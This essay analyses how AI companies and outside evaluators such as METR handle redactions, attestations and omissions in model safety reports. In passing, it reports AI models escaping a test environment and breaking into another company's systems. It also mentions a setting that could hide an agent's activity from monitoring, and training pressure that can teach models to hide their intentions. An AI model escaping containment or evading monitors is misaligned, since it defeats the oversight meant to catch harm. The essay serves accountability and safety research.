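Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for releasing their cryptographic methods. They may have good reason not to promise a release date, since they can't know how quickly the rest of the world will upgrade, but they could still promise to review the decision on a set date. Navaie's proposed log for AI safety research includes a review date for this purpose.

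A review matters because secrecy usually protects less as time passes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an adversary independently finds a withheld weakness. The chance that they have found it is 14% after three months, 46% after a year, and 71% after two years (1 − 0.95^24). The real rate is unknown and could rise quickly as models improve. Defenders who delay upgrades because the method is still secret would take a growing risk.

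The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, a decision that needs a separate justification. The dates could help an adversary estimate how quickly a model can find such weaknesses, but they would not reveal how to exploit one. They would also show the public how long the companies and the government knew before warning anyone. Once most important systems have moved to the new encryption, there will be little security reason to withhold the dates, even if the methods stay private.

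## How can outsiders check that an omission was justified?

An independent party can privately read what was withheld and publish an opinion for readers who can't see it. In an attestation, that party states that it has seen a particular detail the developer withheld and reports what it concluded. A review of redactions covers a whole document. The reviewer compares the complete report with the public version and comments on the cuts.

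### Attestations under STREAM

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, uses attestations to reconcile openness with safety. A developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if its model report confirms that an independent party, such as a government institute, has received that specific detail, and if that party provides a statement about it.

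The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test is about, which scores would be alarming, and an example question with an answer | Hazardous parts of the example, if readers can still see how complex the task is |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how the grading worked | Parts of the sample instructions to an AI grader |
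| Model elicitation | 3 | The model versions, the active safeguards, and the methods for bringing out the model's full ability | Ways around safeguards, if at least one third party has seen them; other sensitive methods, with an attestation that the elicitation was rigorous |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions | Nothing specific |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or another comparison | Nothing specific |
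| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, and any disagreements | Sensitive information about the disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues think anything short of full marks means the report gives too little information for independent scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared companies' reports with the standard.

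Only the elicitation criteria specifically call for a third party, and elicitation is also the subject on which the Frontier Model Forum's experts couldn't agree. An attestation is a reasonable compromise because an expert can vouch for the effort without describing the technique. Developers can also use attestations for any other detail if they reasonably believe publishing it would be against the public interest.

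### What should the statement contain?

McCaslin and colleagues require only that the attestation be "relevant" to the withheld information, and a wide range of statements could qualify. Suppose the company in the invented bread test withholds its prompts but shows them to an institute. The institute could write any of these statements.

| Attestation | What a reader learns | What remains unclear |
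|---|---|---|
| "The company has shown us its prompts." | The prompts exist | Whether they are dangerous, or any good |
| "A beginner could use these prompts to rescue a loaf." | The company had a good reason to withhold them | Whether the score reflects the model's full ability |
| "The prompts were weak. With better ones, the model answered 46 of the 60 questions." | The published score of 42 was too low, and the model is above the 45-question line for "high" risk | What the better prompts were |

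All three are relevant, but only the last tests the company's conclusion. An attestation can confirm that an omission was justified without showing that the report is right, so readers need the institute to address both questions.

The company also controls the document that contains the attestation. It could refuse to print the third statement and would probably lose only one of 28 points for that test. It could also look for a more agreeable institute. If each institute has a 20% chance of wrongly approving weak elicitation, a company that asks three of them and prints the first approval has a 49% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8^3). Naming the institute before it sees the material would prevent this, because readers would notice if its statement never appeared.

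The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers has a related weakness. In it, an invented company tests 12 threat scenarios and withholds the details as too hazardous. The company reports that six government biosecurity experts examined its methods and confirmed its risk rating. This is helpful, but a signed statement in the experts' own words would be better than the company's paraphrase, since a company could easily shorten "confirmed, with serious reservations" to "confirmed".

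Eight people wrote the standard, and four of them work for METR or SecureBio, organizations that could plausibly provide attestations. They know the work well, but they could also benefit from more demand for it.

### Four tests for a redaction

METR has reviewed whole reports in this way for Anthropic. The first was a pilot report on sabotage risk from the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, meaning the risk that a model would act against its developer's wishes and contribute to a later catastrophe. In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full draft and the proposed redactions, and asked it to comment publicly on them using four tests:

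- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons given to the public
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to the reviewer's disagreements with the report

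METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions in that report justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used the same tests for Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fairly small cuts about data filtering, training methods, differences between models, and internal research; all marked in place | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
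| Justification | METR agreed that the cuts fitted the stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity | METR accepted four cuts labelled as intellectual property, though one was really just commercially sensitive; it would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security" instead of "public safety" |
| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
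| Materiality | Two subjects were material to METR's assessment | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The material redactions in 2025 covered two subjects, both about how much the models had changed. Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more "effective compute" it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details of the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more computing. This information helped METR judge whether Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and whether a report mostly about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1.

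METR recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had cut. In response, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared a compute estimate and some details of how the models differed, so readers learned what kind of evidence was missing. The estimate itself stayed private, which METR considered appropriate.

METR could not directly verify the compute estimate either, so on this point the public has to trust METR, which had to trust Anthropic. The review still helped because METR could check whether the estimate supported the argument.

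The materiality test is too narrow as written because it covers only redactions that matter to the reviewer's *disagreements*. METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk rating applied to Opus 4.1. Readers can't see that evidence, so they need to know that METR relied on it just as much as they would if METR had disagreed. METR disclosed this even though the test didn't require it, but a less careful reviewer could follow the test literally and leave it out.

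These reviews are also limited evidence about hazardous biology. Neither report was about weapons, and most of the redactions protected commercial information. Anthropic attributed only one of the five redactions in the 2026 report to public safety. METR specializes in testing AI systems, so a biologist would have to review a redacted laboratory protocol.

### Omissions that aren't redactions

The four tests don't cover what a report's writers never included, and neither does Anthropic's promise to mark redactions. The Opus 4.6 report relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 Anthropic employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three of the 16 had originally thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed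 up with them.

METR thought the report's wording somewhat overstated the result, and that the follow-up might have pressured the five respondents to change their minds. Their first answers were left out without a redaction, so a reviewer who checked only the redactions would have missed them. METR caught the omission by comparing two of Anthropic's own documents, which any careful reader of both could have done.

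Other omissions are visible only to a reviewer who can question the company. During the 2026 review, METR asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points, and dropped or downgraded some of its criticisms because of the private answers. METR marked where this happened and published some of what it learned, including that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them. But it did not review whether each of these answers should have been in Anthropic's report.

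In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that this might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. METR has published its list of questions but not Anthropic's answers.

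In its next review, in May 2026, METR examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about the danger of AI automating research. It found another problem with a survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR thought the evidence in the section was inadequate, but agreed, based on other evidence including its own tests, that the risk was very low. The main lesson for redactions is that a reviewer needs the underlying data, or at least answers about it, as well as the report's full text.

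Companies can revise a report in response to a review, which makes it harder for readers to see what was originally wrong. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) solved this by publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions and recommending that people read the earlier one. The later review lists the criticisms that METR removed after Anthropic's changes, including two significant and six minor ones.

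### When does Anthropic have to call in a reviewer?

Anthropic allowed these reviews while it was still experimenting with the process. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This could happen if Anthropic's models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

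At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges whether a report's redactions are significant enough to stop readers from assessing the company's conclusions. The policy's wording suggests that any one of them can decide that the redactions are that significant, which is better than requiring them all to agree. The employees who see the full text can't order a review.

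Requiring both conditions leaves a large gap for biology. Suppose a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus but couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic could redact most of the biology section without triggering a compulsory review, because the model wouldn't count as highly capable. Readers would most need an independent opinion in this case, because the redactions would be extensive and hard to question.

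The trust can fill this gap because, since April 2026, it has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the model's abilities. This is probably the strongest safeguard in the policy, since the trustees have no financial stake in the company. However, Anthropic can carry out the review in private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it.

In a full review, the outsiders receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic promises not to withhold anything merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

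The company can give different sections to different reviewers as long as someone outside sees each one. A virologist could then assess the biology, and a computer scientist could assess the section on sabotage. But reviewers who see only some of the sections might not notice when a redaction in one conceals a weakness in another.

By default, the review comes after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The review can still correct the public record and influence the next report, but it may be too late to affect the decision the report was meant to justify. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

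### Who chooses the reviewer, and what can they publish?

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, after consulting the board and with the approval of the trust. Its policy requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and rules out organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic. It also excludes reviewers with close personal relationships at the company and teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic.

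These are good rules, but few organizations have the skills to do this work, and a reviewer that wants access to the next report has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

Under the policy, reviewers also can't disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The restriction is unavoidable, since publishing the redacted text would defeat the purpose of redacting it. But it prevents readers from following up on a criticism. For example, METR believes that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage in the Opus 4.6 report, but its review doesn't identify the passage, so outsiders can't press the company to release it.

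The pilot reviews came with tighter restrictions. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's reviews before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. In 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between models, and disclosed the rewording.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto the 2026 review. It did not use the veto, but that alone is weak evidence that the process was fair, because readers normally see only the reviews that a company allows. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, which gave readers some protection because they could have asked why if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

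### Terms for evaluators inside a company

Reviewers who work inside a company may use its internal systems, question its staff and read its incident logs. Because this shows them far more than a draft report would, the terms of publication matter more. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what the public receives from these embedded assessments.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
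|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | No public accountability |
| A statement that it occurred | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake participation for a good result |
| A summary report | The main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limitations and the recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, the evidence and the unresolved questions as well | A greater risk of exposing secrets or vulnerabilities |

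Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, but the evaluator would control the text and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and explain why it rejected any important ones.

A summary or detailed report can also come with an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it also means the findings will go unpublished if they are bad enough.

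METR's other work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behavior. Their published report is informative and describes their methods, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. However, the agreement gave OpenAI a very broad right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms.

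METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which provided private information and let METR publish without needing their approval. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

Unmarked omissions make the four tests much harder for an outsider to use, because a paragraph could be thin either because the evidence was weak or because information was withheld. METR's own report has this problem, which is strange because METR praised Anthropic for marking its cuts. Combining evidence from four companies may have made marking harder, since the location of a gap could reveal which company had asked for it. METR could still have described the kinds of information it left out.

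### Why let developers redact anything?

Banning redactions would be the simplest way to prevent unjustified ones, but it would also change what developers let reviewers see. In its first assessment inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could disguise an AI agent's activity and stop the company's monitoring system from checking it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A company would be reckless to let outsiders search for such flaws if it couldn't delay or remove details that an attacker could use.

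Developers also have legitimate commercial secrets. Reviewers inside a company might overhear plans or see training methods that are irrelevant to the assessment but useful to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that government, nuclear and pharmaceutical audits also allow redactions.

Outside reviews also carry a legal risk, because a court can force disclosure of a report that a company expected to keep private. Capital One, for example, had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as reviews are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on risks that its less open rivals avoid. Terms that are too harsh may hurt only the most careful companies, or lead them to stop taking part.

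These are good arguments for letting a developer remove particular details, but they don't justify letting it remove anything non-public, which would include nearly everything a reviewer learns inside a company. They are also poor arguments for a veto, because the developer can redact the dangerous sentences and needs to block the report only if it objects to the rest.

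## How consistent have the decisions been?

METR reviewed one company's redactions at a time. To find out whether evaluators handle the same kind of detail in the same way, someone has to compare their reports. In such a comparison, a principled decision to withhold something has four marks:

- The evaluator stated the criteria before seeing the result.
- The evaluator treated similar cases alike, or can point to a difference in risk between them.
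- Readers got a reason.
- The evaluator set a date or condition for reconsidering.

A company can follow a principle and still make the wrong decision, or leave out a virology question on a whim and happen to keep a dangerous one from the public. Readers can't tell that kind of luck from good judgment, so they have no reason to trust the company's next decision.

### Three reports from spring 2025

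In October 2025 Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared OpenAI's model report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each chemical and biological benchmark in the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write.

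For most of the tests, two of the three reviewers separately scored every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Because time was short, only one reviewer did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

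STREAM has 28 criteria, but the comparison used 23 because some are alternatives, such as separate questions about human and automated graders. Eight of the 23 were each fully met by at least one company for at least one test, another eight were at best partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any company. Results for individual tests were much worse than these combined results.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
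|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

STREAM came out after the companies had published their reports, so they hadn't ignored it. They were also among the most open developers at the time. Some others had published no report on their main model, or had published too little about biology to score.

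Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) had found similar unevenness a few months earlier when they examined whether companies tested their models both with and without safeguards, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI tested o1 both ways and published the comparison. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without explaining how often that version refused.

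Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which didn't make clear whether the safeguards were on. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and remove its safeguards, so readers needed that detail more than they did for OpenAI's o1. Hazard is a poor explanation for the omission, since OpenAI had published much more about the same subject.

### Which gaps could hazard explain?

Some of the details missing from the spring 2025 reports could help an attacker, but others plainly couldn't.

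| Missing detail | Missing from | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| An example question | All three reports | Yes, if printed in full; probably not with the pathogen and other key details blacked out |
| Full elicitation methods | All three reports | Some techniques could; the number of attempts couldn't |
| The results that would have changed the company's conclusion | All three reports | Hardly, if given as scores |
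| Human experts' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Confidence intervals for the same test | o3 and Claude Opus 4 | No |

The last two rows are the clearest sign of inconsistency. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and no confidence intervals. Nobody could do harm with either detail.

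Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. Including human scores would have changed how readers saw the model. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

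STREAM also calls for reporting how many times the testers ran each test, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed. The number of runs and the rate of agreement couldn't be hazardous, unlike a detailed answer key.

The safety argument for withholding example questions is stronger. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and how to make them, and printing the whole set would have been reckless. But without even a redacted example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall a fact or plan a procedure. OpenAI had printed a partly redacted example in a 2024 study of biological threats, so it already knew how to redact one when it wrote the o3 report.

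A difference in testing method can hide a dangerous improvement. OpenAI gave its models a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader of the o3 report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed which version it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

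### Did the results support the safety claims?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that companies published impressive scores and then declared their models safe enough without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. This is a more basic complaint than missing details.

OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Of its four biology tests, o3 did well on one where scores were near the maximum and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model below the danger threshold, or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't yet consistently get a user through the key bottlenecks, but the only scores it gave were from six multiple-choice tests.

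The risk of misuse could justify some of Google's omissions, since an attacker could use a list of the bottlenecks that the model can't solve to work out where to look for other help. That risk wouldn't justify leaving out the score at which Google would have reached a different conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were bad at elicitation, and gave three examples, which the post admits are cherry-picked:

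- Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from one Claude model on some AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model.
- Meta ruled out dangerous cyber abilities with tests on which other researchers later did far better. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

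The Google example shows why the number of attempts matters. If attempts are independent, a model with a 15% chance of success on each one has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.85^8). An attacker who can recognize a correct answer can keep trying, so the higher figure may better reflect the danger.

Companies also changed their criteria between reports. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later gave it only one try. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said that a set of biology tests had become so easy that they could no longer rule out danger. It reported results on those tests again for Claude 4 and said its models were below the threshold, but didn't repeat the warning. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but it didn't explain them to readers.

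The developers have a partial defence. Anthropic noted that its scores on the AI research tasks weren't directly comparable with METR's. Companies also base their conclusions on many kinds of evidence, including red-teaming, so it is hard to name a single result that would have changed the outcome. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. The company could revise that set later.

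One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's very high danger thresholds, arguing that short tests reveal little about whether a model can help with a long project. On this view, weak elicitation matters less because even a perfect score wouldn't prove much. But the commenter didn't understand why Anthropic then treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 as safe.

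Anthropic has since avoided part of the problem by assuming the worst. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable because readers don't need proof of a danger the company already assumes.

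The same argument doesn't cover Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic says the model falls short of it because the model has few original ideas, has poor strategic judgment and tends to make mistakes that only experts catch. Readers still need good evidence for this, since it is a claim that a model can't do something.

### What the 2026 system cards leave out

The system card for the Claude 5.1 models came out two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November. Anthropic announced its upgrade in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's latest card at length on biology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report had the lowest scores of the three companies in 2025, but it is too old to rank against these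 cards.

| | Anthropic on known biological weapons (September) | OpenAI on cyber attacks (September) | OpenAI on biology (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example item | A description of each test, but no sample question | An account of one task, with two old software flaws named | Descriptions of tasks, such as modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory |
| Breakdown by task | A score for each test, next to the level that Anthropic considers notable | Scores for each test, some of them split by type of software | Tests grouped by danger threshold |
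| Elicitation | A version of the model without safeguards, for several tests | The software tools, the effort setting, web access and up to 64 AI helpers | For one exercise, a model without safeguards and short, open-ended prompts |
| Reason for omission | None given for the missing sample questions | The flaws may still be unpatched | Publishing the findings could draw attention to harmful insights |
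| Condition for release | None given | Implied: once the software's makers have fixed the flaws | None given |

The reports have improved since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each danger threshold from tests included only for information, and Anthropic sorts its biology tests similarly. This lets readers see which results the companies relied on, which Stein-Perlman had complained they couldn't do. Anthropic now also gives confidence intervals for the virology test.

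Anthropic also updated the software that runs that test, and it published both the old and new scores for two earlier models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and readers can check this against the two sets of scores.

Anthropic also announced that it would drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past safety screening, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. Giving the reason in advance makes it harder for anyone to suspect later that Anthropic dropped the test because of an alarming result.

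OpenAI's omissions about cyber attacks come closest to having all four marks. In one test, GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software while it reported the flaws to the makers. It did the same after the model found its own way to attack a browser and an operating system. It did name two flaws from 2023 and 2024 to explain how the model might have solved a task from memory, but those were already public, so it made sense to treat them differently.

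Published results sometimes still contain clues about the details left out. OpenAI reported that the security company Irregular had used the model to find a flaw that lets strangers read and change data in "a widely-used cloud-based database system". Few systems fit that description, but attackers already have good reason to search them for flaws, so the clue probably adds little.

OpenAI gives less precise reasons for withholding details about safeguards. The public card summarizes an internal report, and the company says the rest of the report is unsuitable for publication, for instance because it might help attackers. Readers can't tell how much was withheld for that reason.

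The most debatable omission comes from a new exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive ideas about biological threats out of a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI withheld the specific findings as an attention hazard, which seems right because the exercise was meant to collect dangerous ideas. But it published the experts' overall verdict that the model is weak at coming up with new threats. The public cannot examine this reassuring conclusion, which rests on two people's judgment. OpenAI could have asked a third expert to read the full findings and state publicly whether they support the verdict.

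Outside testers can fill some of these gaps. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives scores for each benchmark and links to a full account of the methods. It also reports that an early version of the model, with the separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past DNA screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused all of them. SecureBio published the finding after the model's release. It shows readers that the testing made a difference, and attackers can't do much with a weakness that no longer exists.

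Scores for different companies' models are still hard to compare. SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on the virology test, and Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 0.58. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its score. Anthropic tested a version of its model with the safeguards removed, which still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. These differences could easily explain the three-point gap.

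### Similar cases, different treatment

Evaluators can fairly treat two hazardous details differently if one is riskier to publish, for example because it is harder to find elsewhere or because the other concerns a flaw that has already been fixed. The table shows the results of this test for six pairs of decisions.

| Similar cases | How evaluators treated them | Would a difference in risk justify it? |
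|---|---|---|
| Two sets of biology questions | Experts screened the WMDP questions, and the team published them. SecureBio keeps the Virology Capabilities Test private. | Largely. The virology test asks for practical knowledge that is hard to find, while WMDP stops short of it. |
| The UK institute's test results | It hid models' names in May 2024, began naming them by the end of that year, and hid two again in a 2025 comparison of safeguards. | In 2025, yes, because one model's safeguards took an expert only 10 minutes to beat. In 2024, hardly, because basic jailbreaks worked on every model. |
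| Studies of how much AI helps novices | Hong and colleagues published many details of their laboratory trial. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping such methods within trusted networks or an even smaller group. | Yes, for this trial, which used a harmless virus and mostly unrelated materials. |
| Software flaws found or used by GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI named two old ones and withheld the new ones. | Yes. The new ones may still be unpatched. |
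| Anthropic's biology exercises | It named the crop fungus in an exercise on defence, but not the agents in an exercise on designing weapons. | Yes. The details of a defence mostly help defenders. |
| OpenAI's biology questions | It printed a redacted example in 2024 but none in the o3 report of 2025. | Not obviously. Blacking out the dangerous words would have worked as well in 2025. |

Most of the differences have a defensible explanation, but the evaluators seldom gave it. The UK institute, for example, never said why it hid the models' names in 2024. Outsiders can work out a good reason for a decision afterwards, but they can't know whether it was the real one.

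The Frontier Model Forum, which funded the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a seat on its advisory board, was involved in releasing the kind of detail that its own guidance would restrict. A university team that followed the guidance literally would publish less than the Forum's own grantees did. The Forum could easily fix this by adding an exception for studies that use harmless materials.

The two question sets also had different purposes. WMDP's creators wanted other researchers to use the questions, while SecureBio wanted a test that would stay reliable. Two evaluators with equally dangerous questions could therefore make opposite choices about publishing them, and each choice could suit its test's purpose.

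### How far do experts agree about hazard?

If qualified reviewers often disagree about the same passage, some inconsistency is unavoidable, however carefully they work. Many disagreements are on record. Reviewers split over the ARC Evals transcripts, and the US advisory board on the bird flu papers divided 12 to 6 over one paper even after it was revised.

In a recent test, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.1, then rate the model's usefulness on a predefined scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning that it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Another gave it a 0, meaning that it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

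This is only indirect evidence about publication. The experts rated how much the model helped them, not how dangerous it would be to publish its answers, and they may have worked on different scenarios or asked better or worse questions. Still, a reviewer deciding whether to publish a transcript must similarly estimate how much it would help someone. The expert who chose 0 might be willing to publish a transcript that the others would want to withhold.

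A direct test would give several reviewers the same unpublished passages and ask each of them, separately, what to remove. The results would need careful reading, because reviewers can appear to agree simply by leaving most passages alone. Suppose two reviewers read 200 passages and each wants to cut 20, but only 10 passages are on both lists:

| | Second reviewer would cut | Second reviewer would publish |
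|---|---|---|
| First reviewer would cut | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer would publish | 10 | 170 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90%, but each would publish half of the passages the other considers too dangerous. If each had chosen 20 passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is 0.44 ((0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82)), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

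Companies could run this test on their own reports without publishing the passages. If reviewers often disagreed, companies would need more reviewers and clearer criteria, since one person's opinion would be a weak basis for a redaction.

### Haste, money, disagreement or changing models

Honest disagreement could plausibly explain some of the gaps in the 2025 reports. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum couldn't agree on whether to publish elicitation methods, so it isn't surprising that companies left many of them out. But it would not explain leaving out confidence intervals, since there is no serious dispute that they are safe to publish.

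Haste or inattention is a more likely reason for leaving out small, harmless details. Reed and colleagues point out that companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release. The schedule was still tight in 2026, when SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. A company dealing with new findings in the last week may not take the time to copy the human scores from another group's paper.

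The longer a result is missing from a published report, the less haste excuses the omission, because the company can add the result in an update. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3 and listed six sets of changes by the end of the month, including scores for a health test that it corrected after three weeks.

Commercial interest is harder to detect because it could lead a developer either to hide a model's strength in virology and avoid stricter safeguards, or to advertise it and sell the model to laboratories. The published record shows no sign that companies systematically hide bad news, though outsiders can only judge from the bad news that companies chose to publish. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyber attacks, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

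Companies more plausibly left out elicitation methods for commercial reasons, since the methods can be trade secrets. An attestation would have let them keep the methods secret. Reed and colleagues would have given credit for one if the company had cited sensitivity as its reason for withholding the details, but none of the three reports earned any credit for elicitation details. The companies may not have thought of offering one, because STREAM had not yet proposed such statements.

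Models also change quickly, which can justify treating the same detail differently from one year to the next. Transcripts are harmless when the model makes constant mistakes but may be harmful when it outperforms most virologists. But redacting a procedure from one report protects less once many models can explain it. Neither effect explains the differences among the three reports of 2025, because the companies published them within eleven weeks of each other.
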